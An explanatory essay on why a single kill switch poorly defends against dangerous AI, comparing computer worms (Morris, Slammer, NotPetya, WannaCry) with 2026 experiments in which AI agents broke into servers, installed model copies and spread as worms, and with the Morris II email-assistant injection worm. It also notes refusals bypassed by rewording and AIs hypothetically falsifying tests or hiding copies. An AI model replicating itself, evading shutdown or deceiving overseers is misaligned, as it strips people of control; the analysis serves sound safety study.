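# Why a single kill switch is a weak defence against dangerous AI: lessons from computer security

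## The claim that a dangerous AI can simply be unplugged

A kill switch lets someone quickly stop a system or cut off something it needs to run. The emergency stop on a factory floor is a familiar example. In debates about artificial intelligence, the term covers anything from a power cable to a command that halts a program. One of the most common replies to worries about dangerous AI is that an AI is a computer system run by people, so people can turn it off.

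Experience in computer security can help test the claim that a dangerous AI can simply be unplugged. For decades, defenders have dealt with software that copies itself, hides, or runs on machines they do not own, and with organisations reluctant to shut down their own systems. Disconnecting machines helped them, sometimes a great deal, but the profession's standard guidance treats it as one step in a longer response, for reasons that are relevant to AI.

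### The claim at its strongest

Popular versions of the claim offer little argument. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) likens it to the tech-support advice to turn a misbehaving computer off and on again. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that people will "always have something to stop them".

A better version of the claim is that a model cannot run without chips and electricity, and the largest models need a great deal of both. Some proposed data centres would each draw as much power as a small city, which makes them hard to hide. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, told Scientific American in September 2026 that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable" (Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*). He also thought that local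 measures could be enough for the incidents seen up to then. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) concede in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of routes to catastrophe, that an operator can disconnect a model running on known infrastructure, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware, and that this works in many settings.

The claim is that a dangerous AI needs hardware, and whoever controls the hardware can stop it. This is close to right for a model confined to one company's data centre, and an argument against kill switches that denies it is a bad one.

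Vermeer did add the condition that defenders have to know where the system is running. He called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

### What there is to switch off

Part of the trouble is that "the AI" can mean several things, including a trained model and a single run of that model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. Switching off a server ends one run but doesn't affect copies of the file elsewhere.

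An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions by itself, such as running programs, sending messages and logging in to other services. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, uses "kill switch" to mean the ability to interrupt an agent. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), he explains that whoever deployed the agent can do this by denying it computing power, but that the problem gets harder once the agent has acted outside its original environment. His example is an AI that someone uses to spread a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person running it. Stopping the AI would not stop the worm, and defenders would have to interrupt every copy on every infected device at the same time.

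A botnet is a set of compromised computers that one controller commands, typically without the owners' knowledge. Unplugging one computer leaves the rest under the controller's command. If a defender removes the controller, the commands stop, but the computers remain infected and somebody else may be able to take them over.

According to the same RTL Today article, Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, makes a similar distinction for AI, dividing systems into three levels of complexity. At one level, the system is centralised and wholly under its operator's control, so an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice. At the other two levels, AI programs have permission to act on other software, machines or whole systems, and stopping everything becomes much more difficult. Sienicki and Sienicki make the underlying distinction between stopping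 a component and stopping the process it takes part in. If an agent has already sent instructions that other programs are carrying out, its operator can stop the agent without stopping the process.

### Disconnection in incident response

In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to handling computer security incidents that set the field's vocabulary. Its cycle is usually shortened to five steps: prepare, detect, contain, eradicate and recover. Unplugging a machine is part of the third step, containment.

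Preparation covers the plans, tools and authority that a team needs before an incident. Detection means noticing the incident and working out what it is. The time between an intruder's entry and discovery is called the dwell time. A switch doesn't help during this period because nobody has a reason to use it. Containment means limiting what a system or intruder can reach and do. It can start long before an incident. For instance, segmentation divides a network so that control of one part does not give access to the others. During an incident, the NIST guide lists shutting a system down, disconnecting it from a network and disabling some of its functions as containment decisions. These measures give the team time to develop a remedy suited to the case.

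Disconnecting a computer can make the damage worse. The NIST guide describes a compromised computer on which a malicious process regularly contacts another machine. When a responder unplugs the network cable, the failed contact triggers the process to overwrite or encrypt everything on the hard drive. NIST concluded that responders should not assume that taking a computer off the network has prevented further damage to it.

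Next comes eradication, which means removing every foothold of the threat before normal service resumes. It targets persistence, the arrangements that let an intruder return after being removed, such as extra accounts or stolen passwords. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the 2012 guide, lists deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and closing every vulnerability the intruder exploited. It warns that a superficial search leads a team to underestimate the incident, which can then continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching. Recovery restores the systems, ideally from clean backups. After an intrusion by a very capable attacker whose methods are only partly understood, it may mean replacing the hardware of every compromised machine.

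The 2025 guide also replaces the old circular model with six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover), the first three of which run all the time. Nelson and colleagues say they made the change because incidents have changed. Incidents used to be relatively rare and narrow, and response and recovery usually took a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. They want an organisation's policy to state which roles have authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leadership may have to decide whether to shut down critical services.

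This guidance shows that people whose job is stopping hostile software do not regard a stopped machine as the end of an incident. It was written for organisations, from experience, and barely covers AI. It also does not measure how often disconnection fails.

### Five conditions and an argument

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the off-switch reply assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. These three assumptions are worth dividing further because their parts fail for different reasons.

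| Condition | What has to be true | An ordinary way for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection in time | Someone recognises the danger while stopping the system still helps | The harmful activity looks like routine work |
| Completeness | Every copy stops | Someone is running a copy that the operator has forgotten or never knew about |
| Reach | Whoever holds the switch has power over the hardware | The system runs on another company's machines, or in another country |
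| Willingness to act | A person with authority decides to use the switch | A hospital depends on the system and has no fallback |
| Sufficiency | Stopping the system ends the harm | Other people or programs have already acted on its output |

The argument against relying on the switch then runs as follows.

1. A kill switch works as the main defence against a dangerous AI only if all five conditions hold.
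2. In computer security each of the five conditions has failed, even against threats far simpler than an advanced AI.
3. Advanced AI systems resemble those threats in the respects that made the conditions fail.
4. Therefore a kill switch should not be the main defence against dangerous AI.

The first premise is true almost by definition, since the switch has failed if one copy keeps running or nobody is willing to press the button. Requiring all five conditions to hold is demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that each holds nine times in ten. If the conditions were independent, all five would hold about 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). They are probably not independent, since an operator who notices late is also likely to miss copies. Whatever the dependence, all five would hold between 50 and 90 per cent of the time.

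The second premise is historical and the third is an analogy, so the argument is inductive. If the premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable but not guaranteed. "Should not be the main defence" also follows only if the harm from a failure would far outweigh the burden of additional safeguards, which might not be the case for a chatbot that recommends restaurants.

This argument can fail in several places. The most direct objection is to the resemblance, for example that models are too large to spread as viruses do. Similarly, if the most capable models can run only on scarce hardware whose location is known, completeness and reach take little effort to achieve. The historical record is also biased in the argument's favour, because security writers study the outbreaks that spread, not the infected laptops that administrators unplugged in time. The second premise therefore shows that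 the conditions can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

A clever enough switch might weaken the first premise. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop when none arrives. Defenders could then stop a machine without finding it. But somebody would still have to notice the danger and decide to withhold the message, and the model would have to be unable to run on any other chips. Finally, the conclusion is comparative, so relying less on the switch would gain nothing if every other safeguard failed as often and for the same reasons. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure, and it is a real worry for any layered defence.

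### Useless, insufficient, or unsuitable as the first line

Disputes about kill switches often go wrong because the two sides are discussing different claims. One person says a kill switch will not protect anyone from a rogue AI, and another replies that a technician can obviously unplug a server. The reply refutes the claim that the switch is useless, but few careful critics make that claim.

The claim that the switch is insufficient is weaker and easier to defend. It means that some dangerous situations would continue after someone used the switch, so one realistic case, such as Papernot's worm, would be enough to establish it.

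A kill switch is a poor first defence because of how it works. Its insufficiency alone would not show this, since a vaccine that misses some cases can still be the best first defence against a disease. But a kill switch acts only after somebody has recognised trouble, when some harm may already be done. It also usually halts legitimate work along with the dangerous work, which gives the people in charge a reason to wait. A limit on what an agent can reach is in force before anyone suspects a problem, and a false alarm is less disruptive because nothing has to be shut down. Axios describes kill switches as a possible "last line of defense", which seems about right.

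The premises support the conclusion that a kill switch is not enough and, given high stakes and workable alternatives, that it should not be the first line of defence. Someone can accept both conclusions and still want a kill switch in every data centre. A bill before the US Congress that would require developers to keep one is consistent with the argument so far.

### No wish to survive required

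Many discussions of the off switch assume that the AI does not want to be switched off. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay, answers the "just turn the computer off" reply by pointing to malicious software. Its scenario begins with a superhuman AI that intends to kill humanity. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) base much of their argument on "basic AI drives", the theory that an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop subgoals such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. They infer that an unsafe AI would probably falsify tests and hide dormant copies of itself in devices' built-in software.

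The five conditions don't depend on any such theory. Every failure in the table above could happen with a payroll program. An old copy could be running in a forgotten office, the finance director could refuse to stop it on payday, and the wrong payments could already have gone out. Neither a payroll program nor a computer worm has wishes. People can copy a model's weights for their own reasons or decline to switch off a useful system. Sienicki and Sienicki base their whole analysis on the view that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility in the machine.

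Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, said in an AFP article published by RTL Today that talk of kill switches can feed the misleading idea that the main risk of AI is a machine with a will of its own. He thinks growing dependence on AI is the more concrete danger. But dependence is one of the main reasons people hesitate to use a switch, so his point supports the argument that a single kill switch is a weak defence.

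The argument from security history leaves out motives, so it sets only a lower bound on the difficulty of shutting down a dangerous AI. Unlike an accident, an AI that worked to avoid shutdown could attack several conditions at once and choose when to do so. Babcock and colleagues assume that the drives theory is true, but suggest that even if it is false, it may still mark the upper limit of the problem.

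### How the comparison developed

The security side of this comparison predates the worry about AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run somebody else's program and be sure that it cannot leak the customer's data to its owner. Total isolation, under which the program may call no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical, since even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can carry a message. The bill for the service can also carry one, and a program can signal by varying how heavily it loads the computer, which another program can detect from the machine's performance. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for those that, like this last one, were never intended for communication. He thought that designers could in principle block them, with some drawbacks, or limit how much they carried if the customer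 would tolerate some leakage.

In Lampson's setting, the program runs entirely on the customer's own computer, and he can halt it whenever he likes. This does him little good, because a leak generally leaves no sign that would prompt him to act, and halting the program afterwards does not bring the data back.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a "leakproof" environment for superintelligent machines, defined an AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure enclosure. He aimed only for a protocol that might delay harmful effects while people benefited from the system.

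Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy then examined working security tools, first in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which concerned the risks of testing human-level AI, and more fully in the 2017 guidelines. They looked at the main products for running untrusted software in isolation and found that every one had a critical vulnerability discovered in the previous two years. They also argued that physical disconnection from the internet would not be enough, because it leaves the tests, the monitoring systems and the hardware itself open to tampering.

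They recommended several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one would not open the rest. They also recommended tripwires, monitors that shut the AI down when they detect an anomaly. Shutdown in this design therefore backs up the barriers and depends on detection. Developers who tired of false alarms, they worried, might ignore or disable the tripwires. They saw containment as a temporary measure for testing AI systems while researchers worked on making the systems themselves safe.

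By 2023 the discussion had widened from escape to everything that makes a system hard to stop, under the name "un-unpluggability". A system can become hard to unplug because it gains power quickly or unnoticed, has spare parts, can defend or copy itself, or has other valuable things depending on it. Engineers and customers want several of these properties. Spare capacity that keeps a service running through a power cut will also keep it running when somebody cuts the power on purpose. By 2025 people on forums were also comparing models to computer viruses, since both are files and decades of viruses have shown how hard it is to remove files that spread.

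In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki devoted section 13 of their paper to the off switch. They treat control as a property of the whole arrangement of machines, institutions and people. They argue that the capacity to intervene depends on whether people can locate the process, observe it and isolate it, whether anyone has effective authority to act, how far important functions depend on the system, and whether independent fallbacks exist. They write this as a mathematical function but do not specify its form or assign any numbers, and they state that it is not a calibrated index. They also argue that a process spread over many machines and organisations can still be controlled, provided that isolation boundaries, monitoring and shutdown procedures cover all of it.

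## Why switching off machines did not stop computer worms

Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Anyone can turn off a computer they own, but worms have repeatedly kept spreading despite efforts to stop them, mostly because nobody noticed in time or because some copies kept running. A kill switch did halt one famous worm, WannaCry, but the switch wasn't on any of the infected computers.

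### How a worm spreads

A worm first finds another computer. It may try network addresses at random, or read the lists of other machines that an infected computer keeps for ordinary purposes. It then gets in, either through a flaw in software that accepts messages from the network or by logging in with a guessed or stolen password. Finally, it starts a copy of itself on the new machine, and that copy looks for targets too.

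Every copy of a worm does the same work as the original, so no single copy is essential. Once the worm has spread, switching off the computer where the outbreak began achieves no more than switching off any other infected computer.

### The Morris worm and the cost of quarantine

On the evening of 2 November 1988, the Morris worm, named after its author, Robert Morris, began to spread across the internet, which then linked mostly universities and research centres. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the network's 60,000 or so computers within hours. It did no apparent permanent damage, but it kept reinfecting the same machines, and some became so loaded with copies that they could do nothing else.

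By early the next morning, researchers at Berkeley and MIT had captured the program and begun to take it apart. At 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after the first sightings, the Berkeley group used mailing lists and online discussion groups to send out interim steps for halting the spread. But Spafford (1989) recounts in *The Internet Worm* that many sites had disconnected themselves as a "quarantine", which hampered the circulation of the instructions. By about 9 p.m., a simpler remedy from Purdue University was circulating, along with Berkeley's repairs for all the flaws the worm exploited.

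Disconnecting was reasonable for each site, since a computer off the network can neither catch a worm nor pass it on. But it also cut the site off from the fix, which was sent over the same network. Poor preparation was partly to blame. GAO found that nobody was responsible for security across the internet as a whole, and that sites had difficulty getting information, coordinating their response and distributing repairs. A list of telephone numbers might have made the quarantine much less disruptive. People working at human speed still removed the worm from most sites within two days, but it destroyed nothing while they worked.

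### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph of text, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. It fitted into one network packet, and an infected machine didn't have to wait for a reply before trying the next address, so it could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed.

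*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. Code Red, a worm from 2001, infected over 359,000 machines but spread more slowly, doubling about every 37 minutes. Slammer contained no instructions to destroy anything, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

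Within an hour, many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues concluded that the filters reduced congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine long before the first filter was in place. They added that a better-designed worm could have stopped sending traffic after ten minutes. Defenders would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

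### The arithmetic of unplugging

A standard model from epidemiology shows why late or partial disconnection achieves so little. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and I the number infected. The model is

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

where β is the rate at which one copy infects new machines while nearly all the vulnerable ones are still clean. At first I/N is close to zero and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/β. Later, copies waste more and more attempts on machines that are already infected, and growth levels off. Slammer followed this curve closely until its own traffic began to clog the networks.

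Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives an initial growth rate, β, of 0.693/8.5, or about 0.082 per second. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003), a simulation study of defences against worms, calculates β for a randomly probing worm by multiplying each copy's probe rate by the share of all internet addresses that are vulnerable. Slammer's copies averaged about 4,000 probes per second early on, and 75,000 of the 2³² possible addresses were vulnerable, which gives a β of about 0.070. The two estimates are reasonably close, and since 75,000 is a minimum count, a somewhat higher count would bring them closer.

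Now suppose that people are switching off infected machines, so that a fraction γ of them stops every second:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

Early in the outbreak, the number of infected machines grows at the rate β − γ, where β is the rate at which each infected machine infects others and γ is the rate at which infected machines are removed. The number shrinks only if γ is greater than β, which means the average copy has to be stopped before it infects one more machine. For Slammer, the average time before removal, 1/γ, would have to be below 1/β, or about 12 seconds, including copies on unattended machines.

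This version of the model lets a cleaned machine catch the worm again, which was realistic for Slammer. At its peak, the worm probed fast enough to cover over 90 per cent of the internet in little more than ten minutes, so a machine restarted without the patch would probably have been reinfected soon. If defenders took 24 seconds per copy instead of 12, infections in the model would level off with about half of the vulnerable machines infected at any moment. Keeping machines off, or patching them before they return, would eventually reduce that number, but the 12-second threshold for stopping the early growth would not change.

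A single mass shutdown is closer to what most people mean by pulling the plug. If defenders remove k of I infected machines at one moment, the remaining I − k have to grow back to I. During exponential growth this takes

(1/β) · ln(I/(I − k))

The delays for Slammer, starting from 10,000 infected machines, are short.

| Machines switched off, out of 10,000 | Time until the worm is back to 10,000 |
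|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 seconds |
| 5,000 | 8.5 seconds |
| 9,900 | 56 seconds |
| 9,999 | 113 seconds |

These figures slightly understate the delay, because Slammer would already have been running short of new targets by 10,000 infections. Allowing for that raises the first figure from 1.3 to about 1.5 seconds. In general, halving the number of infected machines delays the worm by one doubling time, and only removing the last copy ends the outbreak.

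The same formulas give defenders about 35 hours to stop each copy of a program that doubles once a day, which a competent team might well manage. The comparison with worms therefore depends on how quickly a dangerous AI could copy itself, which researchers can measure.

### How quickly and how widely defenders must act

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues asked what it would take to contain a worm across the whole internet. They based their simulated worm on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine sending ten probes per second. Their simulated defences left the computers running but blocked the worm's traffic, which has the same effect on its spread as switching the computers off.

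Moore and colleagues simulated two strategies for containing a worm. Under blacklisting, everyone starts to ignore an infected machine a fixed time after its infection, so each new infection needs its own response. Blacklisting is the closest equivalent to a switch on every computer. Content filtering recognises the worm's code and blocks it from any source, so one detection is enough to act against all copies. In the simulations, a worm counted as contained if it had infected no more than 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. The researchers ran each setting at least 100 times and used the 95th percentile, because a worm that happens to find several targets early can spread much faster than average.

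Even with every uninfected machine taking part, blacklisting had to react within 20 minutes to contain the simulated worm, and content filtering within two hours. The 20-minute limit is the threshold 1/β from the previous section, which comes to just under 20 minutes for ten probes per second and 360,000 vulnerable machines. The simulated worm doubles about every 14 minutes, while the real Code Red reportedly doubled every 37, so the real outbreak may have allowed more time to react.

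Faster worms leave less time for both content filtering and blacklisting. Against a worm sending 1,000 probes per second, content filtering had to begin within two minutes. That worm's infection rate, β, is about 0.084 per second, almost the same as Slammer's. So even filters installed across the entire internet would have had to start within about two minutes to stop Slammer, and blacklisting would have had to block each infected machine within about 12 seconds. The real filters took up to an hour and covered only some networks.

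Partial coverage was a separate problem. With a two-hour reaction time, the Code Red-like worm still reached over a quarter of its targets when customers in three quarters of the internet's networks had filters. Filtering at the 40 best-connected internet providers worked much better, holding the worm below 5 per cent, because those providers also carry other networks' traffic. But even filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not contain a worm that sent 100 probes per second. They covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, yet the worm infected at least 18 per cent of the vulnerable machines, however fast the filters reacted. It had infected enough machines before the block to keep spreading through the remaining 0.3 per cent.

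The exact percentages come from a model of the 2001 internet and don't carry over to other networks or to worms that choose their targets more cleverly. Moore and colleagues thought containment was more promising than patching during an outbreak, because a computer can detect and block a worm sooner than people can write and distribute a repair, so their study is not an argument against cutting connections. But they ruled out containment that waits for a person to act, at least against fast worms on the open internet.

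### NotPetya at Maersk

A kill switch should be easier to use on a company's own network than on the internet, because the network is smaller and one organisation has authority over all of it. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had both advantages when NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, got into its network in June 2017.

The attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and used it to distribute NotPetya. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the worm reached Maersk. A server in the company's Ukrainian office downloaded the infected update on 22 June, and the malware lay dormant until 27 June. Switching off that server during those five days might have saved the company, but nobody knew there was a reason to. On 26 June an administrator logged on to it, leaving credentials that NotPetya could steal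 and use elsewhere. When the attack began the next day, the worm spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected systems in about an hour.

In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019), Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said the worm infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers. If it grew exponentially from one machine, reaching that number in seven minutes would take about 16 doublings, or one every 26 seconds. The comparison with Slammer is rough, because a worm with an administrator's password doesn't need to probe at random. The machines had the patch for the best-known flaw that NotPetya exploited, but the stolen password gave the worm another way in.

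Maersk's staff tried to stop the worm by switching off computers. Andy Greenberg, a journalist who interviewed people at Maersk, said on the podcast Darknet Diaries that technicians in Copenhagen ran down corridors and went into meetings to unplug computers, and jumped over security turnstiles that the attack had disabled. Banks ordered the whole network shut down. Turning off every computer took more than two hours according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* (2019), or six to eight hours according to its *#Infosec2025* (2025), which covers a later talk by Banks. By either account, the worm had finished spreading long before the shutdown was complete. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. The network shutdown also cut off the desk phones, much as the 1988 quarantine had cut off the people who needed the fix.

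Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, and 17 of its port terminals had trouble with cranes or gates. Estimates of the cost range from $200–300 million in Infosecurity Magazine's 2019 interview to $700 million from Banks in 2025.

Some machines did survive because they were off when the worm arrived. Greenberg thinks Ukraine's Health Ministry probably escaped terrible damage because an administrator took its network offline early in the day. At Maersk, the worm wiped all the domain controllers, the servers that hold every user's account and permissions, except for one in West Africa that had lost power. Greenberg places it in Ghana and Banks in Lagos. Banks estimated that this surviving copy shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks. An uninfected machine is safe for as long as it stays off, but it has to be off before the worm arrives, and at Maersk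 that happened only by accident.

After NotPetya, Maersk stopped relying on people to unplug machines, and its systems now disconnect a suspicious device before anyone contacts its owner. Banks told Computer Weekly that a related program, Bad Rabbit, later infected an employee's computer in Russia but no other device on the network. He also guessed that if administrators had held their special rights only for limited periods, NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000. One later attack and one guess by the person in charge are weak evidence, but they fit the model. Automatic disconnection raises γ, and tighter limits on administrator rights reduce the number of machines a worm can reach.

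### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017, is the best counterexample to this argument. Within about a day it had shut down more than 75,000 computers in 99 countries, including some in British hospitals, according to the news report *Registering a single web address may have stopped a global malware attack*. One person then stopped that version without touching any of the infected machines.

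That person was Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who wrote as MalwareTech. He got hold of a sample that afternoon, ran it on a test machine and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain, so he registered it. This was routine, as he explains in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). His job was to find domains that malicious software used, take them over, count the infected machines that contacted them and look for a way to stop the software. He had registered several thousand in the previous year. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) makes the same point, that somebody was always going to register this domain.

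Each copy of WannaCry tried to connect to that domain before spreading or encrypting anything, and exited if the connection succeeded. If it failed, the copy went ahead. Hutchins didn't know this when he registered the domain, and for a few minutes that evening he feared that doing so had triggered the encryption. He ran the sample again to check. It did nothing when the domain was reachable, but encrypted his test machine when the connection was blocked.

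Nobody outside the attack knew why the check was there. It may have been a deliberate kill switch, but MalwareTech came to think it was a clumsy defence against researchers, whose test systems often answer requests for any domain, even one that doesn't exist. The program would treat a reply as a sign that it was running in a laboratory, and quit. On this theory, registering the domain made every copy act as if it were on a test system.

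The switch worked because it avoided most of the difficulties that defeated the technicians at Maersk. Every copy of that version contained the same address and checked it before doing harm, so one registration affected them all, including copies on machines that nobody had located. Anyone could buy the domain without permission from the owners of the infected computers. Registering it interrupted no legitimate work, so nobody had a reason to hesitate. But the switch could not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and the worm had been spreading for more than five hours by the time Hutchins acted.

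WannaCry's kill switch was also fragile. The data-centre chips that Nitzberg proposed would stop when a message failed to arrive, but WannaCry stopped only when it received an answer from the domain, so somebody had to keep the domain online indefinitely. Hutchins's servers came close to their maximum load on the first day, and a large botnet later attacked the domain. Cutting an office's internet connection while leaving its internal network up could have made things worse, because a copy of the worm inside would have failed to reach the domain and kept spreading to other machines on the network.

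Within three days, a new version of the worm was checking a different domain, so the first registration couldn't stop it. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered the new domain on 15 May and soon saw about one connection per second from machines that would otherwise have become victims. Registration worked a second time only because the new version still checked one fixed address. Other malware uses a changing list of domains, as the Conficker worm had done from 2008, and no registration would stop a version of WannaCry that had no check. The day after the outbreak, MalwareTech warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again, and urged people to patch their machines while they could.

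## Whether an AI system can spread as a worm does

A worm survives an off switch because its copies run on many machines. In 2026 researchers showed that AI models can also copy themselves from one computer to the next, though only on test networks with planted security flaws and no active defenders. How much this weakens a kill switch depends on what spreads, because in some cases one company can still stop every copy.

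### Weights, programs and instructions

If a model's weights spread, the copies can run without contacting the developer, so nobody has a switch that stops all of them. Defenders have to shut down the machines running the copies one at a time, or in groups where one company owns many of the machines.

A small program can also spread while the model it relies on stays where it is. For example, the essay *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the text files that define an agent built with OpenClaw, an agent framework, at about 50 KB, which almost any computer can store and send. But the agent can do very little without a model to call. If that model runs on a company's servers, the company can stop every copy at once by refusing their requests, much as registering one domain stopped every copy of WannaCry, but it has to tell those requests from its customers'. The cutoff also lasts only until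 the program finds another model that is good enough, so it works best while few companies offer one.

Finally, instructions can spread between agents without the agents themselves moving. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with "Morris II", text written to manipulate AI email assistants. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that the text spread when assistants retrieved stored messages and forwarded them. Whoever runs the assistants can stop the spread by turning them off or filtering out the text. If they only turn the assistants off, the text stays in people's mailboxes and could start spreading again when the assistants are turned back on.

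### From separate skills to a working copy

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills needed for self-replication, including obtaining resources, extracting weights, installing a model on new hardware and keeping it running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once, so a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of single attempts would score about 50 per cent. RepliBench also tested the skills separately, so no model had to complete the whole process of copying itself.

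AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, shows success rates on the institute's simplified self-replication tests rising from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Xudong Pan and colleagues got a mid-sized open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to copy itself in 70 per cent of attempts. They had given it direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in.

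A May 2026 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an agent could break into a server as well as copy a model onto it. Air and colleagues told the agent to get into a named server and install a complete working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act. They had planted one flaw in each server. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

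Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33 per cent. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47, or 19 per cent, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. These figures exclude refusals, and the larger model refused in 77 of 124 runs. Refusals offer little protection here, because rewording the request often got round them and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

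Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, again without refusals. Neither copied itself, because the files for those models are not public and the researchers had them install Qwen instead (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). The results therefore show that these models can break in and set up a copy of another model, but not that Claude or GPT can spread. Such results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 2 of 36 runs.

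Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, or about 54 minutes per step. If every copy kept producing another at that pace, their number would double every 54 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for the Code Red worm. But this was one successful chain, and the researchers had set up each machine so that the agent could find the next target. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.

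A success rate of 6 per cent would not by itself stop an outbreak. If each attempt took an hour, a copy would need about 17 hours on average to produce another. Under the spread model used for Slammer, defenders would have about 17 hours to stop each copy, assuming the copy never ran out of targets. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

### A worm that uses its victims' chips

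The experiment by Guan and colleagues, published in June 2026, looked more like a real outbreak. They built a worm driven by an unmodified open-weight model from 2025. They released it in 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent, and in some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

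The worm was designed to run the model only on machines with a suitable chip. On other machines, it was a small program that sent prompts to a captured machine with such a chip. The design therefore spreads both model weights and programs. Because the model runs on captured machines, no AI company could disable the worm by refusing service.

Only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having the right chips to run the model. On a real network like this one, defenders could still block outside connections and stop those five machines, which would leave the remaining copies of the worm with no model to use. But they would have to know which five to stop, and act before the worm reached another network.

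The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because the model has to work through hundreds of steps for every target. The number of infected machines grew linearly at first, whereas Slammer's had grown exponentially. The researchers ran the model on a shared pool of chips, and the worm might have taken longer if it had needed to install the model on each captured machine. When they tested that installation separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

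Patching is less useful against such a worm than it was against Slammer, because Slammer depended on a single flaw, while the AI worm looked for whatever weakness each machine had. When given public information about flaws disclosed after its model was trained, the AI worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues conclude that organisations will have to patch faster and limit which machines can reach one another.

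### How easy the test networks were

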